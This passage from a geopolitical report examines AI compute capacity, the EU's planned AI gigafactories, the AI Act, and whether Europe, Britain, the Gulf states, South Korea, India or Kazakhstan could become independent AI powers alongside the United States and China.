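Mistral says it will spend part of the money on compute for training, but it doesn't say how much compute it has now. Its main selling point is the control customers get from running its open-weight models on their own servers or in Mistral's data centres. Its customers include Airbus, HSBC and more than a hundred other large companies. This business can grow without the best model in the world. Mistral Medium 3.5 was about 15 points behind China's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index in September. Mistral released another open model in the autumn, too late to be included in those figures.

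### Europe's share of compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom, has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. It uses a database of existing and announced AI data centres, in which European capacity is about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031.

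A tenfold increase in Europe's capacity over five years would barely change its share of the world total, because capacity elsewhere would grow too. The forecast has world capacity growing from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls back to slightly more than 5 per cent by 2031, when China has about 15 per cent, the United States a little under 70, and the rest of the world about 11.

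These figures assume that developers build most of what they have announced, which may be optimistic. However, the database misses undisclosed projects.

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would triple Europe's share to 15 per cent. Chip factories are already running close to capacity, so the additional chips would have to come out of other regions' shares. The American share would fall by about nine percentage points, partly because American companies would put data centres in Europe that they would otherwise have built at home. Those chips would count as European by location, but American companies would still control them.

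### The gigafactories

The EU's answer to the problem of control is the AI gigafactory, a very large computing centre with a European operator. On 30 July 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's supercomputing programme, opened bidding for up to seven of them. Four would have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI supercomputers, has about 24,000, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

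At these minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 600,000 H100-equivalents between them, about half of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has.

The headline budget for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion. The EU and its member states would provide €10 billion, and private investors would provide €20 billion. This would pay for about seven sites, since the Commission estimates that each needs at least €4–5 billion (Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026)). But only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states are supposed to match it, and the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs governments' agreement. Most of the public money would also go to buying computing time once the sites are running, so private investors have to pay for most of the construction first.

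Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. In late October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November it moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to finish their budgets (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

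The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies are uninterested, since they tend to submit large tenders at the last moment. An earlier, non-binding round attracted 76 expressions of interest (Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The delay over national budgets is more worrying, because that public money is supposed to attract private investors.

No site has won funding yet. The original plan was to choose the winning sites in early 2027 and have them running within 18 months (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026), so the first could open in the second half of 2028. Before the call opened, Lockwood collected details of some likely bids. A Spanish and Portuguese group led by Telefónica had chosen Móra la Nova in Catalonia, with 54 megawatts at first and up to 179 later. A French group called AION, led by the cloud company Scaleway, was aiming for 200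 megawatts and 288,000 H100-equivalents across several clusters.

At AION's ratio of chips to power, 600,000 H100-equivalents would need about 420 megawatts. That is a fifth of the capacity Europe 2031 forecasts for Europe at the end of this year, and 2 per cent of its forecast for 2031. Stan reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, even allowing for Norway and the United Kingdom being outside the EU. The gigafactories could still affect who controls the compute, but how much of it Europe has will depend largely on private projects.

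European entities must effectively control the company that leads each gigafactory, and foreign governments must have no legal route to its data. The processors will still be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them (european.cloud (2026)). The US government could therefore block further deliveries, although chips already installed would keep working.

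### Rules for a large market

The EU can fine American and Chinese developers even though no European company can match their models. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to anyone who puts an AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

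In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products such as toys would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay does not change the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are the duties that most directly affect the leading American and Chinese companies.

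The largest fine for breaking them is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current annualised revenue, that would be just under $2 billion.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". It works best when a company wants European customers and can't cheaply make a separate version for them. Frontier models partly fit this description. A developer won't train a second model for Europe, so a rule on pre-release testing is likely to affect the version everyone uses. But a developer can easily switch off a feature for European users, or not offer them the model at all. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU in 2024 and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

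Excluding American products would also hurt Europe. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026)). The threat of exclusion is therefore more credible against a single company with close competitors than against American AI in general. Chinese developers have less to lose, because many of them publish their weights and earn little in Europe, and the Commission can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

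Chatham House rightly argues that the ability to shape standards and govern access is a form of power that can raise a middle power's standing. But the EU exercises this power over models that others have chosen to build and sell, and on Brooks and Wohlforth's definition of power as resources, it is an influential customer. The AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research before a model goes on the market. For example, it couldn't have stopped Anthropic from developing Mythos Preview and using it internally, and it wouldn't help Europe build an equivalent.

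### What Britain has

The British government knows more about frontier models than almost any other government of a country where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models under agreements with the companies, in some cases before release. For the joint tests of Kimi K3, it could use American models with some safeguards switched off.

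This access lets ministers learn early what a model can do, but it doesn't let them run the model for their own purposes. The developers or the American government could end the access, for example if relations worsened.

Britain's public computing capacity is modest. Its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, and less than a quarter of JUPITER's capacity. The government plans to increase public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the minimum for one of the EU's three large gigafactories.

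### Which country Gemini belongs to

Britain's strongest claim to be a frontier country is Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, although Google bought it in 2014.

Epoch AI's summary of its capability data attributes every frontier model since 2023 to the United States, but the underlying dataset credits the Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. The difference matters because Gemini models have been among the best. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 the following month, though the margins of error overlap. The number of frontier countries therefore depends on whether Gemini counts as partly British and on how close to the best a country's models must be.

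| Test for a frontier country | Gemini counted as American only | Gemini counted as American and British |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers have set a record on Epoch's index since 2023 | United States | United States, United Kingdom |
| Its best model is within a year of the frontier | United States, China | United States, China, United Kingdom |

Under the strict test with shared credit, the United Kingdom is the second frontier country and China doesn't qualify. Under the looser test, shared credit raises the number of frontier countries from two to three. A choice in one spreadsheet column can make the result unipolar, bipolar or close to multipolar.

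Polarity depends on which government has control, and as Liu and Turobov warned, the location of a company's headquarters doesn't settle that. Alphabet owns the weights and the chips, and it could move the work elsewhere. The American government can restrict what Alphabet exports, as it did in June with Anthropic's models. The British government can regulate what happens in the London offices. It gained the power to block foreign takeovers of sensitive AI companies in January 2022, eight years after the sale.

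If relations between Britain and the United States broke down, Britain might keep many of DeepMind's researchers, but they would need new chips and a new model. Gemini therefore counts as an American model when assessing whether AI is bipolar, although DeepMind is good evidence of British talent.

### The argument for pooling

No European country comes close to being a pole by itself, so several analysts have proposed, with differing aims, that middle powers combine. Brookings argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency", which mostly means being able to choose between suppliers. Liu, who proposed small coalitions, also considers full independence unattainable.

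In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a group of "bridge powers" could train competitive frontier models. They cite Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Members would coordinate their existing and planned data centres and share the first and most expensive stage of training. Each could then adapt the model to its own needs. The members would also pool specialised data and recruit leading researchers from abroad. The group could concentrate on reliable AI for industries that need it, and on research directions where scale matters less.

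Abecassis and colleagues think such a group could assemble enough compute to produce frontier models in the next few years, although it would probably need much more investment to keep up afterwards. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes researchers who grew up in Canada or France and now work for American companies, so it is a better measure of the talent the coalition might persuade to return than of the talent it already has.

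A coalition of Europe and Canada is a reasonable test case because most of its members are already allies, and it includes the United Kingdom, France and Germany as well as Canada's many researchers. The table compares the coalition with China, using compute figures from Europe 2031 and investment and citation figures from the Stanford AI Index.

| Measure | Europe and Canada | China | Coalition relative to China |
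|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute now, by power | about 5% (Europe only) | 11.5% | 43% |
| Share of world AI compute now, in H100-equivalents | about 5% (Europe only) | about 5% | about 100% |
| AI data-centre capacity in 2031 | about 25 gigawatts | about 56 gigawatts | 44% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | about $25 billion | $12.4 billion | 200% |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 19.5% (Europe only) | 20.6% | 95% |

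The 2031 figure adds two large Canadian projects, totalling 3.6 gigawatts, to the European forecast. China leads in gigawatts, but its chips currently deliver only about 40 per cent as much compute for the same power. If that were still true in 2031, the coalition would be slightly ahead in compute.

The combined resources of Europe and Canada are comparable to China's on most of these measures, which on paper supports the argument for pooling. But five Chinese developers had better models than Mistral in September. If Europe and Canada have about as many resources as China and much weaker models, the totals must omit something that affects model quality.

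The 5 per cent for Europe counts data centres by location, including those that American companies run, while the 5 per cent for China counts chips that Chinese companies own and excludes those they rent or smuggle. In a study of data-centre projects outside the United States by Richardson and colleagues, American operators accounted for at least 48 per cent of the investment. If American companies run half of Europe's compute, Europeans control about half as much compute as Chinese companies own.

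The investment figures are also out of date. Four Chinese developers raised about $27 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than the coalition's total for all of 2025. Chinese companies will spend an estimated $139 billion on AI infrastructure this year, mostly from sources not counted in private-investment figures. Nothing similar has happened in Europe, where €3 billion for Mistral was a record.

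### From a sum to a pole

A coalition also has to make decisions jointly, and the gigafactories show how difficult that is. A very large training run needs many chips in one place, but the EU plans to spread its seven sites over at least seven member states and divide the computing time among researchers, companies and public authorities. The minimum size for the largest sites is about 9 per cent of the size of Colossus 2. Governments are more likely to agree to pay if the sites are spread out, but a single site with all 600,000 H100-equivalents would be far more useful to a European frontier developer.

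An earlier Brookings report on AI sovereignty (2026) warned that national programmes could duplicate one another or leave governments with facilities nobody needs. It judged that almost no country could control the full supply chain, from minerals to models. A coalition would do better, particularly if it included ASML, but a coalition of Europe and Canada would still lack Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory chips and Nvidia's chip designs.

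The time needed to build the gigafactories is a further problem. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, it would gain another 21 points in the 18 months between choosing the sites and switching them on. That is about as large as the gap between Mistral and the American leader in September. Airbus took decades to catch up with Boeing, but a good aircraft sells for thirty years, while AI models are replaced much sooner.

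Because of gaps like these, Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* advises middle powers not to try to build frontier models at all, and instead to supply something the leading states need badly enough to keep sharing their best models. The risk is that a leading state later finds another supplier.

Even if Europe built a frontier model, it might not become a pole. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) points out that the world stayed bipolar after Britain and France acquired their own nuclear weapons. The weapons did give both countries some protection and some independence from Washington.

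Brookings' more modest aim of preserving a choice of suppliers is much easier to achieve. It requires chips under European control and good open-weight models from anywhere, but no frontier training run. One copy of Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 35 H100s, so a gigafactory with 75,000 H100s could hold about 2,100 copies. Neither Washington nor Beijing could switch those copies off, although Europe would still depend on foreign developers for the next version.

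## The Gulf states, South Korea and India

If a third pole is forming outside Europe, it is most likely to be in the Gulf states, South Korea or India. Europe has struggled to pay for very large data centres and to agree on where to put them. The Gulf monarchies have money, energy and land, and their rulers can approve projects quickly. South Korea has an electronics industry, and India has a huge pool of engineers.

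### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest outside the United States. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster led by the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls the company.

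None of Stargate UAE was running on 18 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch projected that two buildings would open in December with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents. It projected the full gigawatt for early 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents and a total cost of $38 billion. These dates are quite uncertain because the latest satellite image behind them is from November 2025, before the war with Iran.

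G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, so the cluster counts as Emirati by location and ownership but American by use.

### Chips with conditions

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). A GB300 has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 35,000 of them provide about 88,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei's campus at Horinger.

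The department went further on 10 July 2026, when it let some buyers in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), covers Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, including other state-owned companies. Every end user of the chips must also be on the approved list, so an approved company can't buy them for anyone who isn't.

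The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

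In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and in July it reaffirmed a commitment to match its investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If the UAE finances as much capacity in the United States as it builds at home, its domestic construction can't narrow the absolute gap in capacity between the two countries.

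American critics think the UAE got the better deal. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) judge that Washington significantly relaxed its controls and that it is unclear what it got in return. For example, the approval for government agencies has no expiry date, so the agencies could buy large numbers of chips now and keep running them if relations soured. But Washington can still change the terms for future deliveries. Hancock reports that in November, after Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive, the leader of the Senate Democrats urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills.

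### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025. Aramco, the state oil company, now owns 49% of it, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). At that price, the whole company is worth about $5.3 billion, roughly a quarter of Mistral's value.

Humain's plans are much larger than its resources. It wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Epoch's estimated cost per megawatt for Stargate UAE, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, although Humain could also borrow. Humain also said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and on the same day Washington authorised up to 35,000.

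Some Humain capacity is already operating. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a system using AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers by the end of August. In October Humain and Nvidia announced plans for a further 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The large deployments are due to start in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

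A Saudi state fund agreed in November to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips and up to $373 million for grid connections. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) notes that the chips would need about 25 megawatts, while the connections could eventually supply 1 gigawatt. Saudi Arabia can build power lines on its own schedule, but the July rule does not cover the country, which still needs American licences for its chips.

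### How the UAE came second in the world

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the UAE second in the world for AI computing power and China seventh. It credited the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It also listed only 188,000 AI chips in the UAE, so each chip would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s.

TRG added together the planned and finished sites in Epoch AI's list of AI clusters. Its total for the UAE, 6.4 gigawatts, is possible only if the 5-gigawatt campus counts as built. The mistake also pushes China down the ranking, because the Gulf states announce their projects years in advance and China discloses little about its own. Federal Reserve staff avoided the problem by charting existing and planned clusters separately, and they left China out of the chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

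The table below repeats the comparison using only operating capacity. The American and Chinese figures come from applying Epoch AI's shares by location (72 and 10 per cent) to a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. The Gulf figures rest on the generous assumption that every chip TRG listed was a working GB300.

| Country | TRG's total (H100-equivalents) | Rough operating total, end of 2025 |
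|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 16 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | under 0.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | under 0.15 million |
| China | 0.4 million | 2.2 million |

China had more than four times as much operating compute as the UAE, even on these assumptions. TRG's 5.1 million for South Korea can't be right either, since all countries other than the United States and China had about 4 million combined. If Stargate UAE reaches 1 gigawatt in 2028, it will have nearly as much compute as all of China did at the end of 2025. That would be a lot for a country of about 11 million people, but China will have added much more by then.

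### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 made Gulf data centres military targets. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

The UAE has been revising its plans for an AI data centre campus after Iranian attacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase should go ahead with some extra protection, but the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says that work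 is progressing as planned.

Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training. Developers can split a training run between distant sites, though they need very fast connections and more complicated software. The distance between sites matters much less for answering users' requests.

Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute worldwide, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The largest projects have continued so far. Humain says it is on schedule, and state-backed companies in Abu Dhabi kept building after taking measures to protect their workers.

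The war also brought the UAE closer to Washington. The July rule and its official announcement both cite Emirati support for the American campaign against Iran as a reason for better treatment. The UAE's access to chips therefore improved, but the data centres meant to house them became riskier, and it now needs American help with both.

### Whether money, energy and land make a pole

Cheap electricity gives a country only a limited advantage in AI computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, models trade in AI computing among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so the cost of producing compute differs between countries by only 12–20 per cent. Modest worries about regulation, finance or trust can cancel out that difference. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is credibility with buyers, which includes being politically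 aligned with them.

The Gulf's supply of power is also limited. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

The Gulf states also gain influence by investing in American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first investors in the American Stargate project and has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. In the July rule, Washington promises to look favourably on MGX's applications to import chips, so investment may well help the UAE get them. But a minority shareholder can't move a developer's model weights to its own country or decide who uses the models.

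Lokshin's finding suggests why the Gulf states can't easily turn their data centres into independent power. Their compute is valuable largely because American companies will rent it, and those companies do so because Washington approves. If a Gulf state used its data centres against American wishes, it would risk losing its main customers and its next delivery of chips. It could keep the chips it already had, but it would need its own developers to use them.

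The Gulf's own models don't yet fill that gap. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which topped Hugging Face's ranking of open pre-trained models. Later Gulf models have been less prominent. K2 Think, released in 2025 by Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42, was fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although its 2026 successor uses a base model that the university trained. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM models specialise in Arabic.

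None of the 2026 models that Epoch AI had scored by September came from the Gulf. The best of them from outside the US and China, made by Mistral, was about 17 months behind the leading American model at the usual rate of progress, and the Gulf is probably further behind.

### South Korea

South Korea has several companies that train large models from scratch. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national models and gave them access to chips and data. The goal was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. How hard that target is depends on which tests the ministry uses.

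The ministry planned to drop the weakest teams at regular reviews. In January 2026 it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It ruled that Naver's model wasn't independent enough, because part of it came from Alibaba's Qwen. The teams led by LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remained, and in February the ministry added another start-up, Motif Technologies. SK Telecom's model has 519 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi K3.

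LG's K-EXAONE was the strongest of these models in the first review. It scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index in January, ranking seventh among open-weight models, while the best American models scored about 50. By September, Epoch had not scored any Korean model from 2026, so the length of the Korean lag is uncertain. The lag is more than a year unless an untested model is much better than Mistral's.

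Counts of notable models make South Korea look stronger. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which uses Epoch's data, gives it nine notable language models in 2025, compared with 104 for the United States, 62 for China, six for Europe and two for the United Kingdom. South Korea is third, but with only 15 per cent as many models as China. Stanford's AI Index also ranks it first for AI patents per person. That reflects inventive activity relative to population, but a country needs a large total to be a pole.

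South Korean organisations will own much of the compute they use. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips over several years to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If every chip were as fast as a GB300, they would provide about 650,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the combined minimum for the EU's seven planned gigafactories.

Washington also treats South Korea differently from the Gulf. South Korea belongs to a group of close partners for which the Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce the licence requirement for AI chips. The UAE joined that group in July, but under a special exception in the Federal Register notice, most buyers there still need a licence. South Korea can also offer the United States high-bandwidth memory, which American chip designers would find harder to replace than Gulf money.

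### India

India has a large pool of AI researchers but loses many of them to other countries. Its government has tried to make compute cheaper for those who stay. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, had made about 38,000 chips available by early 2026 at subsidised prices averaging less than a dollar an hour.

Even if each of those chips were as powerful as an H100, together they would have only about 3 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. The pool also serves many universities and start-ups. The government allocated 4,096 H100s to Sarvam AI, the first company it chose to build a national model. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch for use in 22 Indian languages. BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released a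 smaller model that also covers 22 Indian languages.

Most international tests concentrate on mathematics, science and code, so they may miss much of what these models offer a Marathi-speaking farmer. Those tests are still the right ones for measuring distance from the frontier, but none of the 2026 models that Epoch had scored was Indian. India's lag is therefore at least as hard to measure as South Korea's, though Sarvam's smaller models suggest it is longer.

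Private companies are building far more capacity in India than the government, and many of the biggest projects are American. Google announced a $15 billion data-centre hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, twelve times the mission's budget. India, like South Korea, doesn't currently need individual American licences for most AI chips.

### Training without Washington or Beijing

A useful test of independence is whether a country could train a near-frontier model, meaning one within a year of the best, if both Washington and Beijing stopped supplying chips, cloud services, open weights and model outputs. The test assumes that chips already in the country would keep running.

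The final training run might need surprisingly few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in total. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A thousand of them could finish the run in roughly three months, and all four countries probably have that many.

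But K2 is now 17 months old, and K3 has almost three times as many parameters. Developers also need compute for experiments, failed runs and later stages of training, and they need researchers who know which experiments are worth running. Mistral has experienced researchers and access to American chips, but the best of its models that have been scored was still about 17 months behind.

| Country | Chips available at home | Models trained from scratch | Main weakness if cut off |
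|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 253,000 H100-equivalents once Stargate UAE's first phase opens | Falcon, later K2 models | Reliance on foreign companies and staff |
| Saudi Arabia | Tens of thousands of chips licensed | Some Arabic-focused models | Few experienced developers |
| South Korea | Part of an order for 260,000 Nvidia chips | Several, with up to 519 billion parameters | Still more than a year behind |
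| India | About 38,000 in the public pool | Sarvam's, with up to 105 billion parameters | Little compute under Indian control |

None of the four would pass today. The UAE could soon have the most compute in one place, but it would have to take over a cluster built for OpenAI and run it without American support. India has many more researchers, and some of those abroad might return in a crisis, but they would have to share a small number of chips.

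South Korea would come closest. Its national programme already requires teams to train their own weights, and it could replace some of the missing chips because Samsung makes both processors for the Korean start-up Rebellions and the memory they need. It would be hard, though, to keep Samsung's factories running without American tools and parts. Liu and Turobov found that national AI strategies tend to name finished products such as language models but overlook the materials, design and packaging behind them. A cut-off would affect those inputs first. South Korea, unlike the other three, could retaliate by withholding memory from American chip designers, but that would help it end the cut-off rather than train a better model.

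## How closely other countries are tied to Washington or Beijing

Countries that can't build frontier AI alone often get parts of it from both the United States and China. Naver in South Korea and Abu Dhabi's AI university, for example, both used Alibaba's Qwen in their models while companies in their countries were buying American chips. Countries can keep mixing suppliers like this under the loose bipolarity that Kaplan described, but under tight bipolarity nearly all of them have to choose one side.

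Four tests help to show which kind is closer to the truth.

| Test | Tight bipolarity | Loose bipolarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive membership | Joining one side's organisations rules out joining the other's | Many countries join both or neither |
| Punishment | Countries that deal with the other side lose chips, models or investment | They lose little or nothing |
| Technical incompatibility | Each side's chips, software and models work only with its own | Customers can combine them |
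| Cost of switching | Changing sides means rebuilding most of what a country has | Changing sides is quick and cheap |

The answers may differ between parts of the industry. A country could be free to choose its models but not its chips.

### Two organisations with one member in common

Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. Later signatories include Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission signed for the EU as a whole on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*,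 2026).

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise each other very little. They "encourage" joint projects and "intend" to strengthen security cooperation. The firmest passages concern cutting excessive dependencies, acting against dumping, and helping each other enforce existing rules on sensitive technology. The text doesn't name China or stop signatories from joining other groups. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding two days after signing it. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists other criticisms, including a lack of focus and the absence of Canada and Mexico.

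Members get some practical benefits, such as access to shared investment opportunities. At a summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, also announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama (The National (2026)). Thirty-five countries signed a looser "AI Opportunity Statement" at the same summit.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's counterpart. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote international cooperation and global governance of AI (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI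 co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

Pax Silica mainly concerns who makes and supplies the technology, while WAICO mainly concerns who writes the rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the rivalry to the Cold War and considers setting global AI norms a considerable prize. But WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so it is too early to know what the organization will require of its members.

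Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Washington's group and WAICO. If 25 and 37 countries had joined at random from the UN's 193 members, about five would be in both (25 × 37 / 193 = 4.8). Countries therefore seem to be sorting themselves, but this may have little to do with exclusivity, because Washington has mostly recruited rich countries and suppliers of chips or minerals, while WAICO's members come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

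Most countries have joined neither group. The two groups have 61 members between them, or about 80 if the Commission's signature counts for every EU country. That leaves more than 110 UN members outside both, which is far from Kaplan's tight bipolar system.

Counting countries gives Dominica, a WAICO member, as much weight as Japan. If countries were weighted by their role in making advanced chips, membership would already be close to one-sided in favor of Pax Silica, because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all signed its declaration and Taiwan takes part in the group.

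### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The Chinese government didn't appear to mind. At the AI conference that opened the day after the WAICO ceremony, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second, before the UN Secretary-General (RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*).

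Kazakhstan buys from both sides too, but depends on them for different things. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and it had to wait for an American export licence to launch the first. In June it signed agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal and power-station town. The $10 billion plan calls for 100,000 Nvidia processors, and the minister hopes to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. If every processor were a GB300, the site would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, roughly as much as the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

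Kazakhstan uses AI technology from both the United States and China. Its KazLLM and Sherkala models build on weights that Meta published, and a third, AlemLLM, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. Teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence.

If Kazakhstan had to choose between the US and China, the American side would be much harder to replace. Losing 01.AI would leave it without a partner on one model, and it has two others. Replacing 250,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese chips would take more than a quarter of Huawei's 2026 chip output.

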